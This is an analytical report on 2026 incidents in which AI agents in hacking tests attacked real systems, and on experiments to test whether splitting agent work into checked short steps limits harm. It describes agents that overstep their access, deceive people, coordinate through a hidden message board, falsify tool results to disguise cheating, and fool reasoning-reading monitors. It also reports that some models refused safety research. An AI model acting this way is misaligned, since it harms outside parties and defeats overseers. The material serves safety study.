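| An internal research model | Lost its target, which shut down automatically after 24 hours, and went looking for it | Broke into unrelated organisations' systems | It recognised a real company's name and stopped |
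| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke its own target by accident and couldn't quit, because the command for giving up didn't work | Broke into a machine and read one person's private information | It used up its token budget |

Anthropic had no check that interrupted any of these runs. It found three of the incidents in July by searching old transcripts, and it found the fourth, from January, in August.

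In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model spent about 1,800 of its 2,074 actions on the intended target. It came across the real company at around action 1,816 and had downloaded every user's email address by action 1,861. If all actions took about the same time, that part of the attack lasted between 13 and 44 minutes. About 50 actions later, the model deleted a user's account. The long run gave it time to fail at its assigned task and start looking elsewhere, but the attack would have fit into a fairly short step.

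Mythos 5 needed much longer. It settled on its plan within the first 70 actions but didn't publish the package until about action 1,400. It spent most of the time in between trying to get an account with the service that distributes such packages. The harness compacted its context at around action 870, and the plan survived. Of the incidents, this is the clearest case of a harmful plan that depended on a long run, though the run was long mainly because the agent started without the access it needed.

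### What the agent recognised, and whether that stopped it

Anthropic's follow-up experiments come close to testing whether a fresh context would have interrupted Mythos 5. The researchers showed separate copies of the model the result of each action without the history and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies said 79% of the results came from a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised signs of the real internet in about 1% of its actions.

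That comparison exaggerates the effect, because the copies had to answer a direct question and the original agent didn't. In a fairer test, researchers paused the original run at many points and asked each time whether the agent's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to its plan, Mythos 5 acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. This fell to about 15% by action 250 and close to zero after the first compaction, then rose to about 40% after the second. A growing history evidently made the model's judgement worse, and compaction didn't reliably repair it.

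Recognising the danger wasn't enough to stop the model, though. It was most willing to admit possible harm around the time it adopted the plan. When, just before that decision, the researchers added signs that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model noted that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without those signs. Only an explicit statement that the system was live and public made it abandon the plan.

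Reminding the agent that only the systems named in the task were in scope worked better. When the researchers put this reminder last in the context, Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of replays. When three more turns followed the reminder, it stopped in only 40%, and without a reminder it never stopped. This is the best evidence from the incidents for short steps that each begin with the original limits. It isn't a test of splitting, because the agent's earlier misbehaviour was still in the context, and a call without that history might do better or worse.

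Anthropic also tried its newer monitors on the three main incidents. The monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour, and the classifiers in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three. But monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated and the actions as harmless. Reading the reasoning usually helps, but here it would have been safer to judge the actions first, without the agent's explanation.

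### A project that outlasted its agents

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test called ExploitGym, some with budgets large enough to run for days. Perhaps 30–40% of the tasks were accidentally impossible to solve in the intended way.

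OpenAI intended each agent to work alone. But the agents shared an internal service that supplied them with software packages, and some discovered they could leave messages for each other there. About 1,200 agents used the resulting message board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined the attack.

The board served as shared memory for agents that started and stopped at different times. About ten hours after the board started, the agent that had set it up passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The new agent then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. Agents with little budget left volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of success. Some left scripts that reported to the board after the agents had submitted their work and shut down. Technical resets occasionally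 wiped an agent's recent memory but left the board intact. After one such reset, an agent found messages that it had evidently written but could not remember sending.

The agents first extracted data from a Hugging Face server a little over two days after the main board began. According to OpenAI, they then went from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. The elapsed time understates the work involved, since 700 agents working throughout would have put in about 9,000 hours in total. A limit on how long each agent may run does not limit that total.

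OpenAI had an earlier chance to stop this on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert and staff traced it to agents using the package service as an improvised message board. The on-call team advised that the test didn't need to stop. After an outage in early July, OpenAI took the service offline and switched to a copy with none of the old messages. Within two days, agents had built a new board by a different method. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also describes this sequence.

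The model behind most of the attack had trained while agents were using an earlier board, so its weights might have kept a habit of looking for one even after OpenAI deleted the messages. The agents may also have come up with the idea again independently, since the agent that started the main July board didn't know that others had set one up a few hours before.

OpenAI's monitoring had little to do with the attack ending. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues couldn't establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July, and OpenAI didn't link the attack to its own agents until 20 July. Keys and code that the agents had left in the package service remained there after their runs ended. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found them and used them to regain administrator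 access.

### Reckless pursuit of the task, or a hidden goal

None of the investigations found an agent pursuing an aim unrelated to its task. AISI describes the deception in its incident as a by-product of trying to solve the challenge. AISI's instructions hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, and some prompts wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, read the prompt and concluded that the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking them. That conclusion seems lenient, given that an agent invented people to deceive a volunteer. AISI also notes that some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

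In its four incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempts to hide evidence. It attributes the behaviour to recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. It had been more lenient in July, when it took Mythos 5's statements about being in a simulation largely at face value, which it now says it should not have done.

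Concealment alone doesn't show that an agent has a hidden goal. The AISI agent covered its tracks to finish its assigned task. OpenAI's agents worked out within hours how to produce the secret data without solving the task, then spent days looking for ways to make the cheating look legitimate, because they wrongly believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contain tool results that the agents falsified, all apparently as small experiments. The investigators found only rare and weak signs of attempts to deceive humans, such as bland descriptions attached to malicious code.

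Of all the incidents, OpenAI's comes closest to scheming. The agents knew that they were outside their instructions, kept going for days and told no human. Of 100 agents that joined at the peak, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, which points to the reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues measured. But an agent that cared only about its own score should not have given up its run to help others, and some did. One agent still had a very large budget but agreed to end its run after other agents pressed it, reasoning that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero". OpenAI had trained the main model to collaborate, which may fully explain this behavior. Even so, agents that work for each other's success weaken the case for short runs, because their plan can continue after any one of them stops.

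These findings on motive are provisional. Wijk and colleagues had six days on site and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts. Some of the attacking agents ran on that model, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them. Anthropic assessed its own models, though METR has agreed to investigate independently. AISI had not determined when its agents understood they were dealing with real people.

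### Which part of splitting might have interrupted each incident

Nobody has rerun these tests with the work divided into steps, so the entries below are judgments based on the timelines and Anthropic's replays.

| Incident | Shorter runs | Fresh context for each step | Check before any outside action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake identities (AISI) | Some help, but later agents could reuse the accounts | Little help | Very likely to stop it |
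| Malicious package (Mythos 5) | Likely to stop it, unless notes carried the plan forward | Some help, if each step restated the limits | Very likely, if the checker ignored the agent's reasoning |
| Company with a similar name (Opus 4.7) | Likely to stop it, by ending the run before the search widened | Some help, if each step named the permitted target | Very likely |
| Lost target (internal model) | Likely, since the trouble began after 24 hours | Some help | Very likely |
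| Broken target (Opus 4.6) | Uncertain | Little help | Very likely |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | Little help while the board existed | Little help while the board existed | Likely, if someone acted on the result |

The last column looks best because the serious harm in every case involved reaching a system or a person outside the test. A check on that boundary needs only a list of permitted targets and doesn't have to uncover the agent's plan. It would be much less useful where the harmful step looks like ordinary work. In the OpenAI case, people who could have stopped the test had already received an alert, but they misjudged it.

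The entries for fresh contexts are based partly on how the models responded to clearer limits. Opus 4.7 identified the company as real but assumed it had permission. In replays, the model touched the company's system about 69% of the time. This fell to 23% when the system displayed a notice that access was not allowed, and to zero when the operator sent an explicit message. Without such a statement, a model starting from a fresh context might have made the same mistake.

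The easiest remedy for two of the incidents is to give the agent a working way to give up, which doesn't require splitting its work. The early Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times. When Anthropic replayed the internal model's run with a working way to give up, the model used it every time, within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. Short steps could make this option easier to provide, since an agent can report that a step is "not possible" and leave the next decision to someone else.

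Anthropic's tests were designed to run for at least ten hours, and there is no matching set of short tests, so we can't tell from these cases whether serious harm takes that long. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of work and found no other incident as severe. That may be because short runs are safer, or because very few of those transcripts combined a hacking task with an accidental internet connection.

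### How much of this applies to a business

These agents were told to break into computers, and they ran with safeguards switched off. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, its newer models took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. An insurer's weather call gives the model no reason to attack anyone and, if the developer has set it up sensibly, no connection through which to do it.

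An office job could let an agent do harm sooner, though. Mythos 5 took more than a thousand actions trying to get an account, and Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 before it came across a database of real people. A business gives its agents accounts and customer records at the start because they need them to do their work. An agent authorized to send payouts could do serious harm in its first call, before a limit on the length of its run took effect.

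## Experiments that could measure the effect of splitting

We can't tell from the 2026 incidents how much splitting helps, because nobody ran the same jobs with and without it. A lab or an insurer could make that comparison with a more ordinary job. Suppose an agent has to settle 20 food-spoilage claims after a storm, with three actions for each: look up the facts, decide the payout and send it. Its instructions cap each payout at AUD 250 and forbid changing a customer's bank details without phoning the customer first. The agent could do harm in a single action, such as overpaying a claim, or through several, such as changing a customer's bank details during one claim and later paying that customer's second claim into the new account.

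### Eight conditions and a ninth

The experiment would vary three features, each with two settings, which makes eight combinations:

- Length: the agent works through all 60 actions in one run, or the harness ends the run after every three actions and starts another.
- Context: each new piece of work receives the full transcript so far, or only the original instructions and a few fixed fields, such as the claim number and the amount already paid.
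- Checks: a reviewer can block a payout before it goes out, or nobody reviews anything.

Every condition uses the same model, tools, number of actions and limit on how much the model may write. One long run has no natural point for clearing the context, so its fresh-context version needs a reset partway, say after action 30. The harness should copy the original instructions word for word into every fresh context, or the experiment will mostly measure the loss of rules that Chen found. The reviewer should check every payout in the long runs as well as the short ones. If the short runs got 20 reviews and the long run got one at the end, the effect of extra checking would be mistaken for an effect of short steps.

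Short runs with a shared context are a useful control. The model receives almost the same text as it would in one long run, so the results should be nearly the same. If they differ, the most likely reason is the wording of the step instructions.

The ninth condition keeps the short runs, fresh contexts and checks, and changes only persistent state, by adding a notes file that every run can read and write. The reviewer reads everything a run writes, including the notes. If violations increase, the researchers can repeat the test with notes from an honest run of the same job. A drop back to the rate without the notes file would mean that the content of the notes, and not just the extra text, caused the increase.

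The researchers would also need to vary where the bad goal comes from. They could use an unmodified model, a copy they had trained to divert payouts to a certain account, and an unmodified model that reads a planted document during the first claim. The three positions lead to different expectations for the trained copy:

| If this is right | Shorter runs and fresh contexts | Checks | Adding the notes file |
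|---|---|---|---|
| Short, checked steps leave little room for a plan | Fewer violations | Far fewer, especially when harm takes several actions | Little change, since the reviewer reads the notes |
| A learned goal survives any division of the work | The agent tries as often as before | Fewer attempts succeed | Little change |
| Stored state restores the long horizon | Fewer violations that take several actions | Some reduction | Those violations return to nearly the shared-context rate |

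The argument about learned goals doesn't apply to the planted document, and fresh contexts should help in that case unless the notes include the document's instructions.

More than one position could be right. The trained copy might overpay single claims equally often in every condition, but carry out the two-part theft only when it has a transcript or notes. The researchers should therefore count harm that takes one action separately from harm that takes several.

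### What to count

Each job needs four scores:

- Departures from the assigned goal: actions that conflict with the original instructions, whether or not the agent hides them.
- Covert violations: actions that break a stated rule and that the agent also conceals, for example with a false file note.
- Violations caught: the share of all violations that the reviewer blocks before they take effect. A program that knows the true bank details has to count the total, because a reviewer can't count what it missed.
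- Useful work: the number of claims the agent settles correctly.

In the conditions without checks, the reviewer can still run without affecting the agent and record what it would have blocked. These records would show whether violations are easier to notice in short runs or long ones.

The experiments must also measure useful work, because an agent that does nothing breaks no rules. Suppose the agent settles 18 of the 20 claims in one long run and commits a violation in 1% of jobs. With the work split, it settles nine claims and commits a violation in 0.5% of jobs. The number of violations per settled claim is the same in both cases. An insurer would have to run the split version twice to settle 18 claims, and would then expect as many violations as from the long run.

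This problem has occurred in real tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. It found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, frequently refused to do safety-related research.

Counting refusals can also change a success rate substantially. The 45% success rate for Claude Mythos 5.2 in AISI's weakest sandbox would be about 16% if refusals counted as runs. Both rates are valid but measure different things, so an experiment on splitting should report refusals separately in every condition.

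### How many runs it would take

A model that commits a violation in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without one (0.99 to the power 300). So if researchers see no violations in 300 runs, they still can't rule out a true rate of nearly 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an insurer that runs thousands of such jobs a year could have dozens with violations.

Comparing two conditions takes far more runs. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there, and want an 80% chance of detecting one that is (80% power). If the true rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of runs needed in each condition is roughly

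n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Fall in the violation rate | Runs needed in each condition |
|---|---|
| From 20% to 10% | about 200 |
| From 10% to 5% | about 430 |
| From 1% to 0.5% | about 4,700 |
| From 0.1% to 0.05% | about 47,000 |

The trained copy is a sensible starting point because researchers can make it misbehave often. At a misbehavior rate of 20%, testing all nine conditions would take about 1,800 runs.

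For an unmodified model with a 1% rate, 4,700 runs in each of the eight main conditions comes to 37,600. Researchers can find the average effect of checks with about 9,400 runs in total by pooling the four conditions that have checks and comparing them with the four that don't. But much of the disagreement is about combinations, such as whether fresh contexts help more when someone also checks the work. Detecting a half-point difference between two effects takes about four times as many runs as detecting a half-point effect, so testing a combination requires about 37,600 runs in total.

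Each job counts as one trial, however many actions it contains, because actions within a job aren't independent. One bad decision can lead to several violations, and counting each action separately would inflate 4,700 jobs into 282,000 trials. The share of violations caught will be less certain than the other scores. At a 1% violation rate, 4,700 jobs produce only about 47 violations, which leaves a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points.

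### An existing comparison of single agents and workflows

*A Sober Look at Agentic Misalignment in Automated Workflows* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with workflows on six benchmarks covering coding, data analysis, science and competition maths. It used five older models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-4o. In the workflows, an orchestrating agent created roles for the other agents, which took turns and shared a memory.

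The workflows often helped weaker models and sometimes hurt stronger ones. Claude 3 Haiku's score on a coding test rose from 61.6% to 79.8%, but GPT-4o's score on physics problems fell from 82.4% to 61.8%. With GPT-4o, a workflow also used about 11,400 tokens per task, compared with about 950 for a single agent. When the researchers let the single agent make 15 attempts and took the best, using about 14,250 tokens, it beat the basic workflow on two of three benchmarks. This is a good reason to hold total computing fixed, since otherwise the effect of extra computing can look like a benefit of splitting.

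The study didn't test for hidden goals. Ye and colleagues use "misalignment" to mean that an agent follows generic habits instead of its assigned role, which leads the team to miss the right answer. They measured task accuracy, not covert violations or an agent's pursuit of its own aims. All the agents in a workflow shared a memory, so the study can't show the effect of giving each agent a fresh context. It also added reviewers only to the workflows. The OneDayAgent experiment by Zheng and colleagues is closer to the design needed because it switched splitting and checking on and off separately, but it didn't measure violations either.

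Some of the findings would still help in planning the experiment. In one test, Ye and colleagues gave three agents very different roles on maths problems. One had to solve the problem, another to check the solution without solving it again, and the third only to format the answer. Only 34.2% of turns matched the agent's role, and in 58.3% of comparisons two agents did essentially the same thing. Giving copies of a model different roles evidently doesn't make them behave very differently, which fits the argument about shared weights.

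Reviews had the same problem. When a model reviewed its own workflow, it tended to rate even failed runs highly. GPT-4o's feedback on its own workflow cut the error rate by an average of only half a percentage point across four benchmarks, while feedback from a much smaller model trained to find the step that went wrong cut it by about seven points. An experiment on splitting should therefore use a different model from the agent as the reviewer, and keep the same reviewer in every condition.

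### Planted goals

A goal that researchers plant may differ from one that a model picks up by accident. Training a copy to divert payouts might give it a strong, simple habit that appears whenever it has access to a bank account. An accidental goal could be weaker or depend more on circumstances, or the model could be better at judging when not to act on it. The trained copy also has its goal in every call because the researchers put it there, so the experiment can measure how much splitting limits a model that already has such a goal, but not how often ordinary training produces one.

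Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes from several lines of evidence together that unknown, severe misalignment across many contexts is "very unlikely" in the company's models. From the company's experience with adversarially designed training alone, it concludes only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely".

The unmodified model avoids this problem, but it may misbehave so rarely that the experiment would again need a large sample. If splitting affected both versions of the model in the same direction, that would be better evidence than either result alone.

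### Models that suspect a test

凤凰网 reports that in 96% of runs of a pre-release test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The test was an alignment evaluation, which examines whether a model behaves as intended, so the figure doesn't describe ordinary office work. A model can also consider the possibility without believing it or acting on it.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a measurement that comes closer to the effect on behaviour. It reports that Anthropic reviewed transcripts of its own behavioural audits with tools that examine a model's internal workings. These tools linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the behaviour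 better or worse, or by how much. The criticism is fair, because without such an estimate nobody knows how far to adjust the results.

The worst problem for an experiment on splitting would be a model that suspects a test more often in one condition than in the other. A model has more chances to notice that the customers are fictional in a run of 60 actions than in a run of three. Suppose it commits violations in 2% of jobs when it suspects nothing and never when it suspects a test. If it becomes suspicious in 90% of the long jobs and 50% of the split ones, the researchers will record violation rates of 0.2% and 1%. Splitting will appear to make violations five times as likely, although it only made the test harder to recognise.

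Researchers could reduce this problem by using records of real claims and by measuring suspicion in every condition, such as by pausing some runs to ask the agent about it. They should also give the agent the same information about the reviewer throughout. OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they learned that a monitor was watching, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon has written in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it.

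Bad behaviour can be evidence of misalignment even when a model suspects it is being tested. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated AISI's July incident in simulations. Claude Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour from a suspicious model is weaker evidence, because the model may behave well only when it thinks someone is watching.

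### What a low rate leaves unexplained

If a business splits its work and has no incidents for a year, that doesn't show that splitting prevented them. The model might not have been capable of a covert plan, or might have had no tendency to attempt one. In the formula from Balesni and colleagues, a low value for any of the three factors can make the product small.

The same question arises with Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, in which the company judged the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment to be low. It based this judgment on separate claims about what the models can do covertly, how likely they are to be misaligned, and how well safeguards would limit the damage. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but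 mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

The difference matters because limited ability is the explanation least likely to remain true. If it is correct, the risk could rise with the next model even if Anthropic keeps every safeguard. The same would be true of an insurer whose agents had behaved well for that reason. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

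Anthropic and AISI also disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in tests based on the July incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives the two explanations as improved training and awareness of being tested. Either would produce a low rate of misbehavior in the tests, but only improved training would be likely to keep the rate low in ordinary use.

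### What linked deployment records could add

Records of real work would avoid some of these problems, because the agents would have less reason to suspect a test and there would be enough jobs to study rare events. Some behaviour may also appear only in real use. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before letting its staff use Mythos Preview more widely as an agent. Anthropic acknowledged that the most concerning behaviour emerged only later, in monitored use, and that long runs were hard to test thoroughly in a short time.

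These experiments need records that link the calls belonging to one job, and Anthropic can't reliably link those calls for customers' own agents. A harness could attach the same random number to every request in a job, so that the model provider could group the calls without learning whose claim it was. If the number also covered later sessions and the notes they shared, researchers could trace a bad payment back to the session that wrote the note that led to it.

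A good experiment would assign jobs at random to be split or not, because comparing businesses that split their work with businesses that don't would be misleading. An insurer will probably put the most checks on its riskiest claims, so checked work could show more violations even if the checks help. An insurer that was already considering fresh contexts could use them for a random half of its claims for a few months and pass on the full transcript for the rest. Both approaches would be normal ways to run the system, and irreversible steps could keep their checks throughout.

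The records would still show only the violations that somebody recognised. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic's first search for break-ins during its security tests covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across that set, which contained the fourth incident, only while collecting transcripts for METR. The later, much wider search used a first scan to pick out 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review, and that scan might have missed incidents without obvious signs of internet access.

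A business can estimate what share of violations its search misses by planting some itself. If an insurer adds 100 fictional jobs to its records, each with an unauthorised change of bank details, and the search finds 60, it probably misses at least 40% of real unauthorised changes, since an agent trying to hide a change would make it harder to find.
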